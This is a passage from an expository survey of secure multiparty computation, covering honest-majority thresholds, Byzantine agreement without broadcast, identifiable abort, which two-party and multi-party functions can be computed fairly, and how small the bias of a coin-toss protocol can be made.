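The three-party example fails because nobody can tell which of the shares is false. Rabin and Ben-Or solved this by giving each share a tag. In a simple version, the dealer gives the holder a share s and a random number y, and gives another party a random nonzero number b and the value c = s + by. When the holder later hands over s and y, the other party checks that s + by equals c.

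If s is 72, y is 20 and b is 3, then c is 132, or 31 modulo 101. To pass off 73 as the share, the holder would have to change y to 87. The holder can't work that out without knowing b, and a guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. With a modulus of a hundred digits, the chance is negligible. Once the honest parties can recognise false shares, they no longer need to outvote them, and t + 1 good shares are enough to recover the secret. The threshold therefore returns to n > 2t.

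Multiplication again needs a proof, and Beaver found one that works without cryptographic assumptions. Alice has shared a, b and c and wants to show that c = ab. She also shares a batch of disguised products, each of the form (a + r)(b + s) for random r and s. The group opens a random half of them to check her multiplication, and compares c with the other half without revealing a or b. A wrong c escapes detection only if every product in the opened half is right and every product in the other half is wrong. With a batch of 20, Alice would have to guess which 10 products the group will open, out of 184,756 possible selections.

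Tolerating any minority requires accepting this small chance of error. Beaver notes that n > 3t is the best possible bound when no error is allowed. For most purposes a chance of one in a trillion trillion makes no practical difference, so the more important change is the need for a broadcast channel, which many real networks don't have.

### Agreement without a broadcast channel

On an ordinary network, A can tell B one thing and C another. If B then tells C what A said, C has two conflicting reports and can't tell whether A or B is lying. Leslie Lamport and colleagues called this the Byzantine generals problem. In its standard form, every party starts with a bit, all honest parties must end with the same bit, and if they all started with the same bit, they must keep it. Lamport and colleagues showed that this is possible with plain messages only if more than two thirds of the parties are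 honest.

*Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2018) builds on a short proof of this by Fischer and colleagues. Suppose a protocol for three parties, A, B and C, withstands any one malicious party. Take two copies of each party's program and connect the six in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. Give A, B and C the bit 0, and A′, B′ and C′ the bit 1.

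The protocol wasn't designed for a ring, but each program still has the two kinds of neighbour it was written to communicate with. B and C receive the same messages as in a real run where a malicious A simulates the other four programs. Both started with 0, so both must output 0. By the same reasoning, A′ and B′ must output 1. But C and A′ are also neighbours, and they receive the same messages as an honest C and an honest A would if B were malicious, so they must agree. This contradicts their outputs of 0 and 1, so no such protocol can exist. The argument extends to more than three parties by having each of the three simulate a third of the group.

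This argument fails if the parties use digital signatures, because a malicious A could no longer simulate B′ and C′ without signing messages in their names. In the simple case, B can show C the bit that A signed, and if C holds a different bit with A's signature, the two signatures prove that A cheated. With signatures, agreement is possible however many parties are corrupted. But the parties must already agree on whose key is whose, which requires a trusted setup or a broadcast channel earlier on.

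Without either, a corrupted third of the parties can do far more harm to a coin toss than Cleve's small bias. Cohen and colleagues describe an attack with a much longer ring. A corrupted C first simulates the whole ring, repeating the simulation with fresh random numbers until one distant program gives the output C wants. It then lets the real A and B take the places of two neighbours in the ring. No message from A or B can reach the distant program before the protocol ends, so that program's output stays the same. All neighbours must agree, so the whole ring, including A and B, ends with the output C chose in advance.

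Cohen and colleagues proved that some functions can still be computed safely without a broadcast channel when t is at least n/3 but below n/2. A function with one common output qualifies exactly when there is one particular output that any n − 2t parties could force by choosing their inputs. For three parties and t = 1, this means that any single party could force that output. Three laboratories could therefore safely find out whether at least one of them had a serious incident, since any laboratory can force a "yes" by reporting one. They could not safely compute XOR or a majority vote.

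### Half or more corrupted: abort, and learning who quit

With a broadcast channel or signatures, the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues still gives security with abort when up to n − 1 parties are malicious. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy and correctness, but the parties can no longer let a majority recover a missing party's secrets, because a corrupted majority would use that ability to learn the honest parties' secrets. Any one party can therefore stop the computation by quitting. In *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (2006), Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues remark that the guarantee is nearly useless in a large group, since any single voter in an election could prevent a result.

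Identifiable abort guarantees that whenever a run fails, the honest parties all agree on the name of at least one corrupted party. The original protocol already had this property, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson note in a summary, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*. Every message goes out in public with a proof attached, so everyone sees whose message is missing or whose proof is wrong. This doesn't work on private lines. If A says that B stopped sending and B denies it, C can't tell which of them is lying, as in the Byzantine generals problem.

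How useful it is to identify a cheater depends on whether most parties are honest. In *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, Cohen and colleagues describe how an honest majority can turn identifiable abort into guaranteed output delivery. The parties first compute shares of the result that only a majority can combine. If someone quits at this stage, the corrupted minority has too few shares to learn anything, so the others expel the quitter and start again. A run succeeds after at most t + 1 attempts, and the honest parties then have enough shares to recover the result.

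A corrupted majority can combine its shares and learn the result before the honest parties do. If the parties rerun a coin toss after every expulsion, the majority can abort each toss it dislikes by sacrificing one member. With t members to lose, it gets t + 1 tries. Identifiable abort therefore deters cheating only if expelled parties lose something, such as a deposit or their reputation.

The thresholds have not changed since the 1980s, and researchers have turned to how efficiently protocols can reach them. In *On the Round Complexity of Dishonest-Majority MPC*, Cohen, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied how many rounds protocols need without an honest majority or a broadcast channel. They proved that if the number of corrupted parties may grow with the size of the group, no fixed number of rounds is enough for all honest parties to agree on whether to abort. But a constant number is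 enough on average, even if 99% of the parties are corrupted, given signatures and some further cryptographic tools. Combining earlier methods gave an average that grew with the logarithm of the number of parties.

Identifiable abort turned out to be harder. If the honest share of the group shrinks toward zero as the group grows, no protocol can provide it in a constant number of rounds, even on average. A group may therefore have to wait longer to learn who broke off the computation than to learn only that it failed. For small groups, bandwidth may matter more than rounds. De Viti and colleagues compared current protocols on tasks such as sorting and matrix multiplication. They found that protocols for an honest majority scale better to more parties, while those for a malicious majority can be limited by network capacity.

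### Why one protocol can't cover both cases

A group rarely knows in advance how many of its members are corrupted. It would like one protocol that guarantees output if the cheats are a minority, and that falls back to security with abort if they are a majority. Ishai and colleagues asked in 2006 whether such a protocol exists. Let s be the number of malicious parties against which it guarantees output, and t the larger number against which it gives security with abort. In general the two guarantees are compatible only if

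s + t < n.

Shamir's secret sharing shows where this trade-off comes from. If n members each hold a share and any k shares reveal the secret, the scheme keeps the secret from k − 1 colluders and can still recover it after n − k members quit. These two numbers add up to n − 1. A group of five that wants privacy against four colluders must therefore require all five shares, which lets any single member block the result.

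This settles the question for tasks with several stages, such as storing a secret now and opening it later. The answer is less clear for a function that the parties compute only once, because nobody has to store a secret. Ishai and colleagues ruled out a general solution here too, using a three-party game. C picks 0, 1 or 2, and A enters a guess. B learns the number if the guess is right, and otherwise learns only that it is wrong. With an ideal trusted party, A and B together get one guess.

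Now suppose the protocol must guarantee output against one malicious party and keep C's number private from two. If A disappears, B and C must finish without it, using a substitute for A's guess. A and B can exploit this by playing honestly until they can tell whether A's guess was right, at which point A disappears. B continues with C as if it were honest and gets the answer for the substitute guess as well, so the coalition gets two guesses instead of one. The protocol cannot make the substitute always equal A's guess, because B and C do not yet know enough about what A entered. (If they do, they can carry out the attack against A instead.)

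This proof covers only protocols with a constant number of rounds, because it needs one round in which the coalition's knowledge increases by a noticeable amount. Jonathan Katz dealt with the general case in 2007. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010), which merges the two papers, rules out a single protocol for all functions.

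There are exceptions for particular adversaries and functions. If the corrupted majority is only semi-honest, a two-phase protocol works for any function that the parties compute in one go. The parties first run a protocol for a dishonest majority, which gives them shares of the result. If nobody quits, they combine the shares. If someone quits, they start again with a protocol for an honest majority. A semi-honest majority never quits, so it never reaches the second phase. Anyone who does quit is malicious, and the protocol assumes that malicious parties are a minority. If they are actually a majority, they can force the second phase and read every input.

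Voting is a different kind of exception. Ishai and colleagues let the parties rerun the count after each abort and expel whoever caused it. A coalition learns no more from several totals than from one, because it can subtract its own votes from the first total to get the number of honest votes for each side. So the votes stay private even against a malicious majority, and a malicious minority can't block the count. But a malicious majority can look at the total, abort and change its votes before the rerun, for example to force a tie. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the group worries more about exposed votes or a rigged outcome.

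For functions in general, the thresholds are as follows. Guaranteed output includes privacy, correctness and fairness.

| Corrupted parties | Largest number if n = 10 | Type | What the parties need | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t < n/3 | 3 | Malicious | Private lines | Guaranteed output, with no error and against unlimited computing power |
| t < n/2 | 4 | Semi-honest | Private lines | Privacy against unlimited computing power |
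| t < n/2 | 4 | Malicious | Private lines and a broadcast channel | Guaranteed output against unlimited computing power, with a tiny chance of error |
| t < n/2 | 4 | Malicious | Trapdoor functions, and a broadcast channel or signatures | Guaranteed output against limited computing power |
| t < n | 9 | Semi-honest | Trapdoor functions | Privacy against limited computing power |
| t < n | 9 | Malicious | Trapdoor functions, and a broadcast channel or signatures | Security with identifiable abort, but not fairness |
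| s or t, with s + t < n | For example, s = 3 and t = 6 | Malicious | Trapdoor functions, and a broadcast channel or signatures | Guaranteed output up to s, security with abort up to t |

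## 2008 to 2015: the functions that can be computed fairly after all

For two decades, no one challenged the belief that nothing of interest could be computed fairly without an honest majority, even after a standard definition of security emerged in 1991. In *On Fairness in Secure Computation*, Gordon (2010) thinks the most likely reason is Cleve's result for XOR. Gordon and colleagues refuted the belief in 2008 with a fair protocol for Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer.

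### Who is richer?

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a wealth level of 1, 2 or 3. The answer is 1 if Alice's level is higher than Bob's, and 0 otherwise.

| | Bob has 1 | Bob has 2 | Bob has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice has 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice has 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alice and Bob begin with an ordinary protocol that offers security with abort. It prepares two lists of three entries instead of giving them the answer. Alice's list has the answer at the position of her level and blanks elsewhere, and Bob's list has it at the position of his. The protocol splits every entry into two random shares, one for each of them, and adds tags like those of Rabin and Ben-Or so that neither can alter a share unnoticed. If either of them aborts at this stage, the shares reveal nothing yet, and the other computes the answer alone, as if the quitter had level 1.

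Three rounds follow. In round k, Bob sends his share of entry k in Alice's list, and then Alice sends her share of entry k in Bob's list. If Alice has level 2, she finds a blank in round 1, the answer in round 2 and another blank in round 3. Both continue to the end, so neither can tell when the other got the answer.

If Alice quits in round k, she has read Bob's message for that round but not sent hers. If Bob doesn't already have the answer, he computes it as if her level were k. If Bob quits in round k, the last message he read was from round k − 1, so if Alice doesn't already have the answer, she computes it as if his level were k − 1 (or 1, if he quits in the first round).

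Suppose Alice has level 2 and quits in round 3, after learning the answer. If Bob has level 1 or 2, he has the answer too. If he has level 3, he assumes that she also has level 3 and outputs 0, which is correct even though her level is 2. As Gordon explains, quitting after learning the answer reveals an upper limit on one's level. Alice can have the answer by round k only if her level is at most k, and if Bob is still waiting, his level is at least k. She therefore isn't richer than Bob, so 0 is correct.

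She could also quit before she learns anything. The table below covers all 27 cases, three to a row. The last column gives the level Alice could have entered with an ideal trusted party to leave Bob with the same outputs.

| Alice's level | Quits in round | Has the answer? | Bob's output if he has 1, 2 or 3 | Same as entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
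| 1 | 3 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |

Whenever Alice has the answer, the last column shows her own level, so Bob's output is correct. In the other rows she has learned nothing, and quitting has the same effect on Bob as understating her wealth. She could do that with a trusted party too. The cases in which Bob quits work out the same way:

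| Bob's level | Quits in round | Has the answer? | Alice's output if she has 1, 2 or 3 | Same as entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | No | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

Cleve's attack fails here even though Alice often learns the answer before Bob does. She can change Bob's output by quitting only while she knows nothing about the answer, and even then only to an output she could have caused by entering a different level.

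The number of rounds equals the number of levels, so the method suits small ranges. Comparing fortunes of up to a million dollars, to the dollar, would take about a million rounds. Computing AND requires only two levels. Alice enters level 2 if her bit is 1 and level 1 otherwise, Bob does the reverse, and Alice is richer only if both bits are 1. Flipping both inputs and the answer gives OR.

### Functions that contain an XOR

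A function has an embedded XOR if two of Alice's inputs and two of Bob's give four answers that form the table of XOR. In the function's table, these answers are the corners of a rectangle in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ. "Do we have the same level?" has an embedded XOR because levels 1 and 2 give the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The comparison table has no embedded XOR, and Gordon and colleagues showed that their protocol works for every function without one, as long as the number of possible inputs is small. If two rows of such a function's table each had a 1 where the other has a 0, those rows and columns would form an embedded XOR. So for any two rows, one must have a 1 everywhere the other does, and sorting the rows and columns by their number of 1s produces a staircase like the one above.

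A natural guess is that an embedded XOR makes fairness impossible. Gordon and colleagues disproved this with a small example:

| | Bob enters 1 | Bob enters 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice enters 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice enters 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice enters 3 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice could enter only 1 or 2, this function would be XOR, and two random inputs would give a fair coin toss. But she can force the output to be 1 by entering 3, even with a trusted party, so Cleve's theorem doesn't apply. Making her prove that she entered 1 or 2 wouldn't guarantee a fair toss. Bob would still need an output if her proof failed, and Gordon points out that a fair protocol might rely on Bob treating her as if she had entered 3.

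The protocol for this function hides the round in which the answer arrives. In the preliminary phase, it picks a secret round by repeating a draw with a one-in-five chance of success until it succeeds. Before the secret round, each entry in both lists is a decoy, computed from the recipient's own input and a fresh random input for the other person. From the secret round onwards, every entry is the true answer. If one person quits, the other outputs the last value received.

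Alice can learn the true answer and keep it from Bob only by quitting in exactly the secret round, which she can't recognise. If she quits earlier, she has seen only decoys, and if she quits later, Bob already has the true answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob both enter 1, so the true answer is 0, and Alice quits in round 1 if she sees a 0. She sees a 0 with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 = 3/5. Bob then has only a decoy, which is 0 with probability 1/3. The probability that both end with 0 is therefore 1/5, and the probability that Alice sees a 0 while Bob outputs 1 is 2/5.

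With a trusted party, she could produce exactly the same result. One time in five she enters 1, and both get 0. Otherwise she tosses a coin to stand in for the decoy. If it shows 0, she enters 2 or 3, and Bob gets 1 with overall probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5. She doesn't know Bob's input, but if she enters 2 a third of the time and 3 otherwise, the probabilities also match when he has entered 2.

This comparison explains the choice of one in five. If each draw succeeded with probability p, the probability that both end with 0 would be (1 + p)/6 in the protocol. With the trusted party it would be at least p, because Bob gets the true answer whenever Alice does. These probabilities can be equal only if p is at most 1/5.

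A fair protocol can therefore still leave Alice with the right answer and Bob with the wrong one, as happens in 2 out of 15 runs in this example. But when Alice sees a 0 in round 1, it is the real answer only a third of the time, and she can't tell when it is. Gordon compares her to someone who quits before the protocol starts and guesses. Her guess may be right when Bob's answer is wrong, but that doesn't make the protocol unfair.

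The protocol may also end before the secret round arrives. With 100 rounds, the chance is (4/5)¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. The security parameter is a number, such as the key length, that determines how small the chance of failure must be, and the number of rounds must grow faster than its logarithm. Gordon and colleagues proved that every fair protocol for a function with an embedded XOR needs this many rounds.

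The proof starts from a limit on what Alice can do when a trusted party computes the function. Suppose Bob picks 1 or 2 at random. Alice can learn his input by entering 1, or force him to output 1 by entering 3, but she can't do both. The chance that she guesses his input and he also outputs the bit she wants is at most 1/2. If the last message of a protocol made much difference, someone could beat this limit by looking at the answer before deciding whether to send that message. Dropping the message would therefore at most roughly quadruple the chance of error.

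They could then drop the message before it, and so on. With two messages per round and r rounds, the error grows by a factor of at most 16ʳ. If r grows only as fast as the logarithm of the security parameter, 16ʳ is a fixed power of that parameter, so a negligible error stays negligible. Alice and Bob could therefore compute XOR reliably without exchanging any messages, which is impossible.

### The full answer for two parties

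Asharov's *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* showed which functions the secret-round protocol can and can't compute fairly, but left some unresolved. In 2015, *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, by Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, settled the question for every function with a fixed, finite set of inputs and a one-bit answer that both parties receive.

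Their test uses affine combinations of the rows of the function's table. To form one, multiply each row by a number, positive or negative, so that the numbers sum to 1, and add up the results. A function has a fair protocol exactly when some affine combination of its rows, or of its columns, consists entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s. (The protocols also assume that oblivious transfer is possible.)

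| Function | Rows | Affine combinations | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 × (0, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (0, 0) | Yes |
| OR | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) | Yes |
| XOR | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | a × (0, 1) + (1 − a) × (1, 0) = (1 − a, a) | No |

For XOR, the two entries always add up to 1, while the entries of (0, 0) add up to 0 and those of (1, 1) add up to 2. The columns are the same as the rows, so checking them gives the same result.

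Any function that lets one party force the answer passes the test, because its table has a constant row or column. A function can also pass when neither party has this power. Asharov and colleagues give an example whose table has the rows (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1). Adding the second and fourth rows and subtracting the first gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and the four rows' coefficients, −1, 1, 0 and 1, sum to 1.

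The proof again compares a cheat who quits with one who uses a trusted party. To imitate an Alice who quits too early, the second cheat draws an input at random, with all inputs almost equally likely. Alice's real input must be slightly less likely than the rest, to compensate for the times when she quits in the secret round. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the cheat has to redistribute the missing weight without affecting Bob's output. The cheat does this by using a combination of rows that gives all 0s and has coefficients that sum to 1. For AND, all of the weight goes to the input 0. Some coefficients may be negative, but if the secret round is unlikely enough, they only slightly reduce probabilities that start well above zero.

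To cover every function that passes, Asharov and colleagues changed one detail of the protocol. In the round before the secret one, Bob receives a fixed bit instead of a decoy. The change protects Bob because, in the original version, Alice's true answer and Bob's last decoy both depend on his input, and she can exploit this.

In the four-row example, suppose Bob picks input 1, 2 or 4 at random and flips the answer if he picked 1. With a trusted party, he ends with a 1 two thirds of the time whatever Alice does. In the original protocol, Alice can enter 1, then quit in round 1 if she sees a 1 and in round 2 if she doesn't. If the secret round has a one-in-five chance of being round 1, this lowers Bob's chance of ending with a 1 from 66.7% to 65%, an effect that the fixed bit removes.

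Nikolaos Makriyannis had already shown in 2014 that a fair protocol for a function that fails the test would let Alice and Bob generate correlated random bits, which an extension of Cleve's theorem rules out. The simplest case is XOR, which yields a fair coin.

Almost no functions can be computed fairly when Alice and Bob have equally many possible inputs, but almost all can when one of them has more than the other. The belief of the previous two decades was therefore roughly right only for functions with equally many inputs on each side. If Alice and Bob are supposed to receive different answers, it is still unknown whether some functions can be computed fairly.

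### OR and majority in larger groups

With more than two parties, the honest ones must also agree with one another after somebody quits. Gordon and Katz (2009), in *Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority*, nevertheless found a fair protocol for OR that works for any number of parties, even if all but one are corrupted. It needs a broadcast channel. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

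1. Every party broadcasts a commitment to its bit. If anyone fails to do so, the honest parties output 1 and stop.
2. The parties compute the OR of the committed bits, using a protocol that only the lowest-numbered remaining party can abort.
3. If that party aborts, the others expel it, count its bit as 0 and return to step 2. They also expel anyone whose bit doesn't match the commitment.

Suppose laboratories A, B, C and D are corrupted and enter 0, while E is honest and enters 1. A sees that the answer is 1 and aborts before E can see it. The others expel A and start again, and B, C and D can each do the same. After that, only E is left, and it outputs 1, the same answer A saw at the start.

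If A enters 1 instead, the answer is 1 whatever E entered, so A learns nothing about E's bit. If A then aborts, its 1 disappears from the next run, and B learns E's bit. The coalition could have learned this bit from a trusted party by entering 0s from the start.

Expelling quitters and starting again makes OR fair, though it doesn't do the same for a coin toss. A coalition that has learned anything about the honest parties' bits must have entered only 0s, and removing a 0 never changes the answer. The commitments prevent the coalition from changing its bits between runs. There are at most as many attempts as parties, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the size of the group. AND works the same way with 0 and 1 swapped.

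Gordon and Katz also gave a fair protocol for a majority vote among three parties, two of whom may be corrupted. It uses a secret round, and they proved that any fair protocol for this vote needs more than logarithmically many rounds. This is surprising because if two of the voters act as one party, the vote becomes a simple comparison, which Alice and Bob can compute fairly in a fixed number of rounds. The extra rounds are needed only when the three voters are separate. Two corrupted voters can learn the third one's vote by voting 0 and 1, or outvote it by voting the same way. With a trusted party they can't do both, but a protocol with too few rounds would let them get around this limit by choosing which of them quits.

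They couldn't extend this protocol to larger groups. Asharov and colleagues later settled the case in which at most half of a fixed, even number of parties are corrupted. Here, a function can be computed fairly if and only if every division of the parties into two equal groups gives a two-party function that can be computed fairly. Their protocol runs a separate computation for every such division, so it becomes impractical as the group grows.

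Dachman-Soled's *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* avoids this for some functions that depend only on how many parties enter 1. It also gives an efficient protocol for majority votes among eight or more parties that withstands n/2 + 1 corrupted parties, or six out of ten. Tolerating many more is difficult because the few remaining honest parties must be able to finish after everyone else quits. Any group of that size therefore needs enough information to recover a result. A large corrupt coalition contains many such groups, so it could recover several intermediate results at once and compare them before deciding whether to quit.

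### Fair delivery of false inputs

Fairness concerns who receives the answer and does not make anyone's input truthful. Suppose five laboratories use the OR protocol to find out whether any of them had a serious incident. If only laboratory A had one but enters 0, all five receive the answer 0, which is false. The protocol has still worked correctly, since a trusted party given the same inputs would also return 0.

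The protocol does guarantee that if an honest laboratory such as E enters 1, every honest laboratory outputs 1, even if the other four collude. But a laboratory can also make the honest ones output 1 by entering 1 without having had an incident, or by refusing to send its commitment. The same applies if auditors' verdicts are combined with OR. The protocol protects a warning that an auditor gives, but not one that a corrupted auditor withholds. To discover A's false 0, the others would need evidence from outside the protocol, such as an incident log that A can't alter.

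## 2009 to 2021: how small the bias of a coin toss can be made

Cleve proved that a two-party coin toss of r rounds has a bias of at least 1/(8r + 2). The best protocol known at the time had a bias of order 1/√r. With 100 rounds, these figures are about 0.12% and 4%, and cryptographers needed 23 years to find out which was closer to the smallest achievable bias.

In the older protocol, Alice and Bob toss r coins, where r is odd, one after another by Blum's method, and the majority decides the outcome. If one of them quits, the other tosses the missing coins alone. *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2022) attributes the idea to an unpublished 1985 manuscript by Blum and four others.

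Alice still sees each coin before Bob does. If she wants the result to be 1, she can quit at the first coin that shows 0, and Bob then has to toss that coin again. The new toss turns the 0 into a 1 half of the time, but a single coin changes the majority only if the others are tied. With 101 coins, the other 100 split evenly about 8% of the time, so Alice raises her chance of a 1 by about 4 percentage points.

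The number of 1s among r coins typically differs from r/2 by about √r/2. It is spread over a range of order √r, so the chance of an exact tie is of order 1/√r. Khorasgani, Maji and Mukherjee (2019), in *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing*, give the largest possible bias from repeating one toss as 1/√(2πr), so limiting the bias to 1% takes 1,592 coins. They found a better protocol that needs only 625, but its bias also shrinks as 1/√r.

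### Why 1/√r looked final

In 1993, Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo proved that a cheating party with unlimited computing time can bias any r-round two-party coin toss by at least order 1/√r, even if it can cheat only by quitting early.

Their proof follows the probability that the toss will end in 1, given the messages so far. This probability starts at 1/2 and ends at 0 or 1. Nobody can predict from the earlier messages whether the next one will raise or lower it, so the changes partly cancel, and r steps of size s typically add up to a change of only about s√r. Some steps must therefore be of order 1/√r for the probability to reach 0 or 1. Khorasgani and colleagues quote the exact result that a step of at least 1/(32√r) occurs with probability at least 1/5.

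The person about to send the message that causes such a step knows about it first. The other person's default output still reflects the earlier probability, so the sender can gain by quitting. (If the default output doesn't match the earlier probability, a cheat can exploit that mismatch instead.)

A real attacker may be unable to calculate this probability, because the messages can contain commitments that it might have to break. But Moran and colleagues explain why the result still seemed to settle the matter. In the 1993 model, cheats can quit but not lie, so a party can commit by choosing a bit in private and announcing "I am committed". The bound therefore covers any protocol that uses commitments only as sealed envelopes, whatever is inside them, as all the known coin-tossing protocols did.

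### The secret round

Moran and colleagues got around the bound in 2009 by using oblivious transfer, which can do more than commitments can. Their protocol hides the round in which the result arrives, much like the fair protocols for functions with an embedded XOR. Moran and Naor had used the same idea in 2005 for a coin toss with tamper-evident seals. A simple version works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob run a protocol with security with abort, which picks a secret round i* between 1 and r, each equally likely, and a random result c. It prepares a list of r bits for each of them. Before position i* the bits are random and unrelated, and from i* onwards they all equal c. As in the fair protocol for the millionaires' problem, each of them gets one tagged share of every bit.
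2. In each round, they exchange the shares of their next bits, and Bob sends first.
3. If one of them quits, the other outputs the last bit received, or tosses a coin if there isn't one yet. If nobody quits, both output c.

As in the fair protocols, Alice can gain only by quitting in the secret round, when she knows c and Bob still holds a random bit. If c is the result she doesn't want, quitting in that round gives her an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss.

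She can't recognise round i* when it arrives. If her list continued with fresh random bits after i* instead of repeating c, it would look the same to her up to and including round i*. Her decision to quit therefore depends on random bits that have nothing to do with i*, and she quits in that round with probability at most 1/r. When she does, she improves her chances by at most 1/2, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). Bob can't bias the result at all, because Alice always gets it first.

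Moran and colleagues also give an attack that nearly reaches this limit, in which Alice wants a 1 and quits as soon as she sees a 0. With three rounds, it works out like this:

| Secret round | Alice sees only 1s up to that round | Bob ends with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9/16 |

If she never sees a 0, the result is 1. If she quits, Bob has a random bit. The average of the last column is 31/48, so the bias is 7/48, or 14.6%, just below the limit of 1/6.

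The final version of the protocol halves the bias by alternating who learns each entry first. The lists have 2r entries, and Alice learns the odd-numbered ones first and Bob the even-numbered ones. Alice can therefore cheat only if i* is odd, and Bob only if it is even. Each message carries two shares, which keeps the protocol to r + 1 rounds. Drawing lots once to decide who goes first throughout would be simpler, but it would not reduce the bias from an adversary who could wait for the draw before choosing whom to corrupt.

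The resulting bias is at most 1/(4r − c), where c is now a small constant, while Cleve's minimum is 1/(8r + 2). The table leaves out c and uses the approximate formula for the majority protocol.

| Rounds or coins (r) | Majority, 1/√(2πr) | Secret round, 1/(4r) | Cleve's minimum, 1/(8r + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.025% | 0.012% |

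For a bias of one in a million, the secret-round protocol takes about 250,000 rounds and the majority protocol takes about 160 billion coins. A more careful analysis of the secret-round protocol can't close the remaining factor-of-two gap between its bias and Cleve's bound, because Moran and colleagues know an attack that achieves a bias of almost exactly 1/(4r). So either a better protocol exists or Cleve's bound is too low.

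This is consistent with the 1993 result, because an attacker with unlimited computing time could break the encryption in step 1, read off i* and quit in exactly that round, for a bias of 1/4. The protocol is safe only against attackers who can't break the encryption, and it needs a stronger assumption than Blum's envelopes do.

Some such assumption seems necessary. In *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping*, Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri (2021) proved that for any fixed number of rounds r, a two-party toss with a bias below 1/(25,600√r) would let two strangers agree on a secret key over a public line, at least for infinitely many key lengths. Commitments alone are not known to allow such key agreement. It remained open whether a small bias requires oblivious transfer itself, which every known protocol of this kind uses.

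### Three or more parties

With more parties, a coalition can often recognise the secret round. The honest parties must be able to output a bit no matter which members quit, so the protocol must prepare bits for many different subgroups. If several of these subgroups consist entirely of colluders, the coalition can compare their bits, which are unrelated before i* and all the same afterwards.

Beimel and colleagues avoided this in 2010 for groups in which exactly half of the members are corrupted. With four laboratories, two of them corrupted, laboratory A gets one list of bits, while B, C and D hold the other list in two-of-three shares. If A is corrupted, its one accomplice has only a single share and can't read the second list. If A is honest, the two corrupted laboratories can read the shared list but not A's. Either way, the coalition sees only one list, as in the two-party protocol.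 If A quits, the others recover the latest bit from their list, and if two of the others quit, A announces the latest bit from its own. For any even number of parties, the bias is about 1/(2r).

Beimel and colleagues extended the method to any corrupted share below two thirds, but the bias rises steeply as the corrupted parties' margin over the honest ones grows. Two unrelated bits agree half the time, but ten all agree only once in 512 times, so a coalition that sees ten bits agree has a much clearer sign that i* has arrived. The number of subgroups whose bits a coalition can read grows exponentially with its margin over the honest parties, and the bias grows exponentially with that number. With three of five parties corrupted, the bias is only about 8/r, or 0.8% for 1,000 rounds.

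The smallest case this leaves out is three parties with two corrupted. Haitner and Tsfadia (2017) explain in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* why a secret round i* fails here. If A quits, B and C must still toss a coin fairly between themselves, so they need a two-party protocol with default bits of its own. If the result is 1, all of those bits must be 1 from round i* on, but before i* they must be mixed. If B and C are both corrupted, they can run their two-party protocol privately at the start of each round and look at the bits. This lets them bias the toss by a constant amount, however many rounds there are.

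The problem is the sudden jump from an even chance to certainty. Haitner and Tsfadia therefore returned to the majority protocol, where no early coin changes the odds by much, and protected it with default bits. In their two-party version, Alice and Bob each receive a default bit just before they see the next coin. Each default bit is 1 with exactly the probability that the majority will be 1 once that coin is known. Quitting after seeing the coin then gains nothing, because the other person's default bit already reflects it.

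Alice can still quit when she sees her own default bit, which is a faint hint about the coin to come. Suppose that the first coin will move the chance of a final 1 from 1/2 to either 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. If her default bit is 1, the coin is favourable with probability 1/2 + Δ, so the chance of a final 1 is now

(1/2 + Δ)² + (1/2 − Δ)² = 1/2 + 2Δ².

The hint is therefore worth only 2Δ², while the coin is worth Δ. With 101 coins, Δ is about 4% and 2Δ² is about 0.3%. In general, Δ is of order 1/√r, so 2Δ² is of order 1/r.

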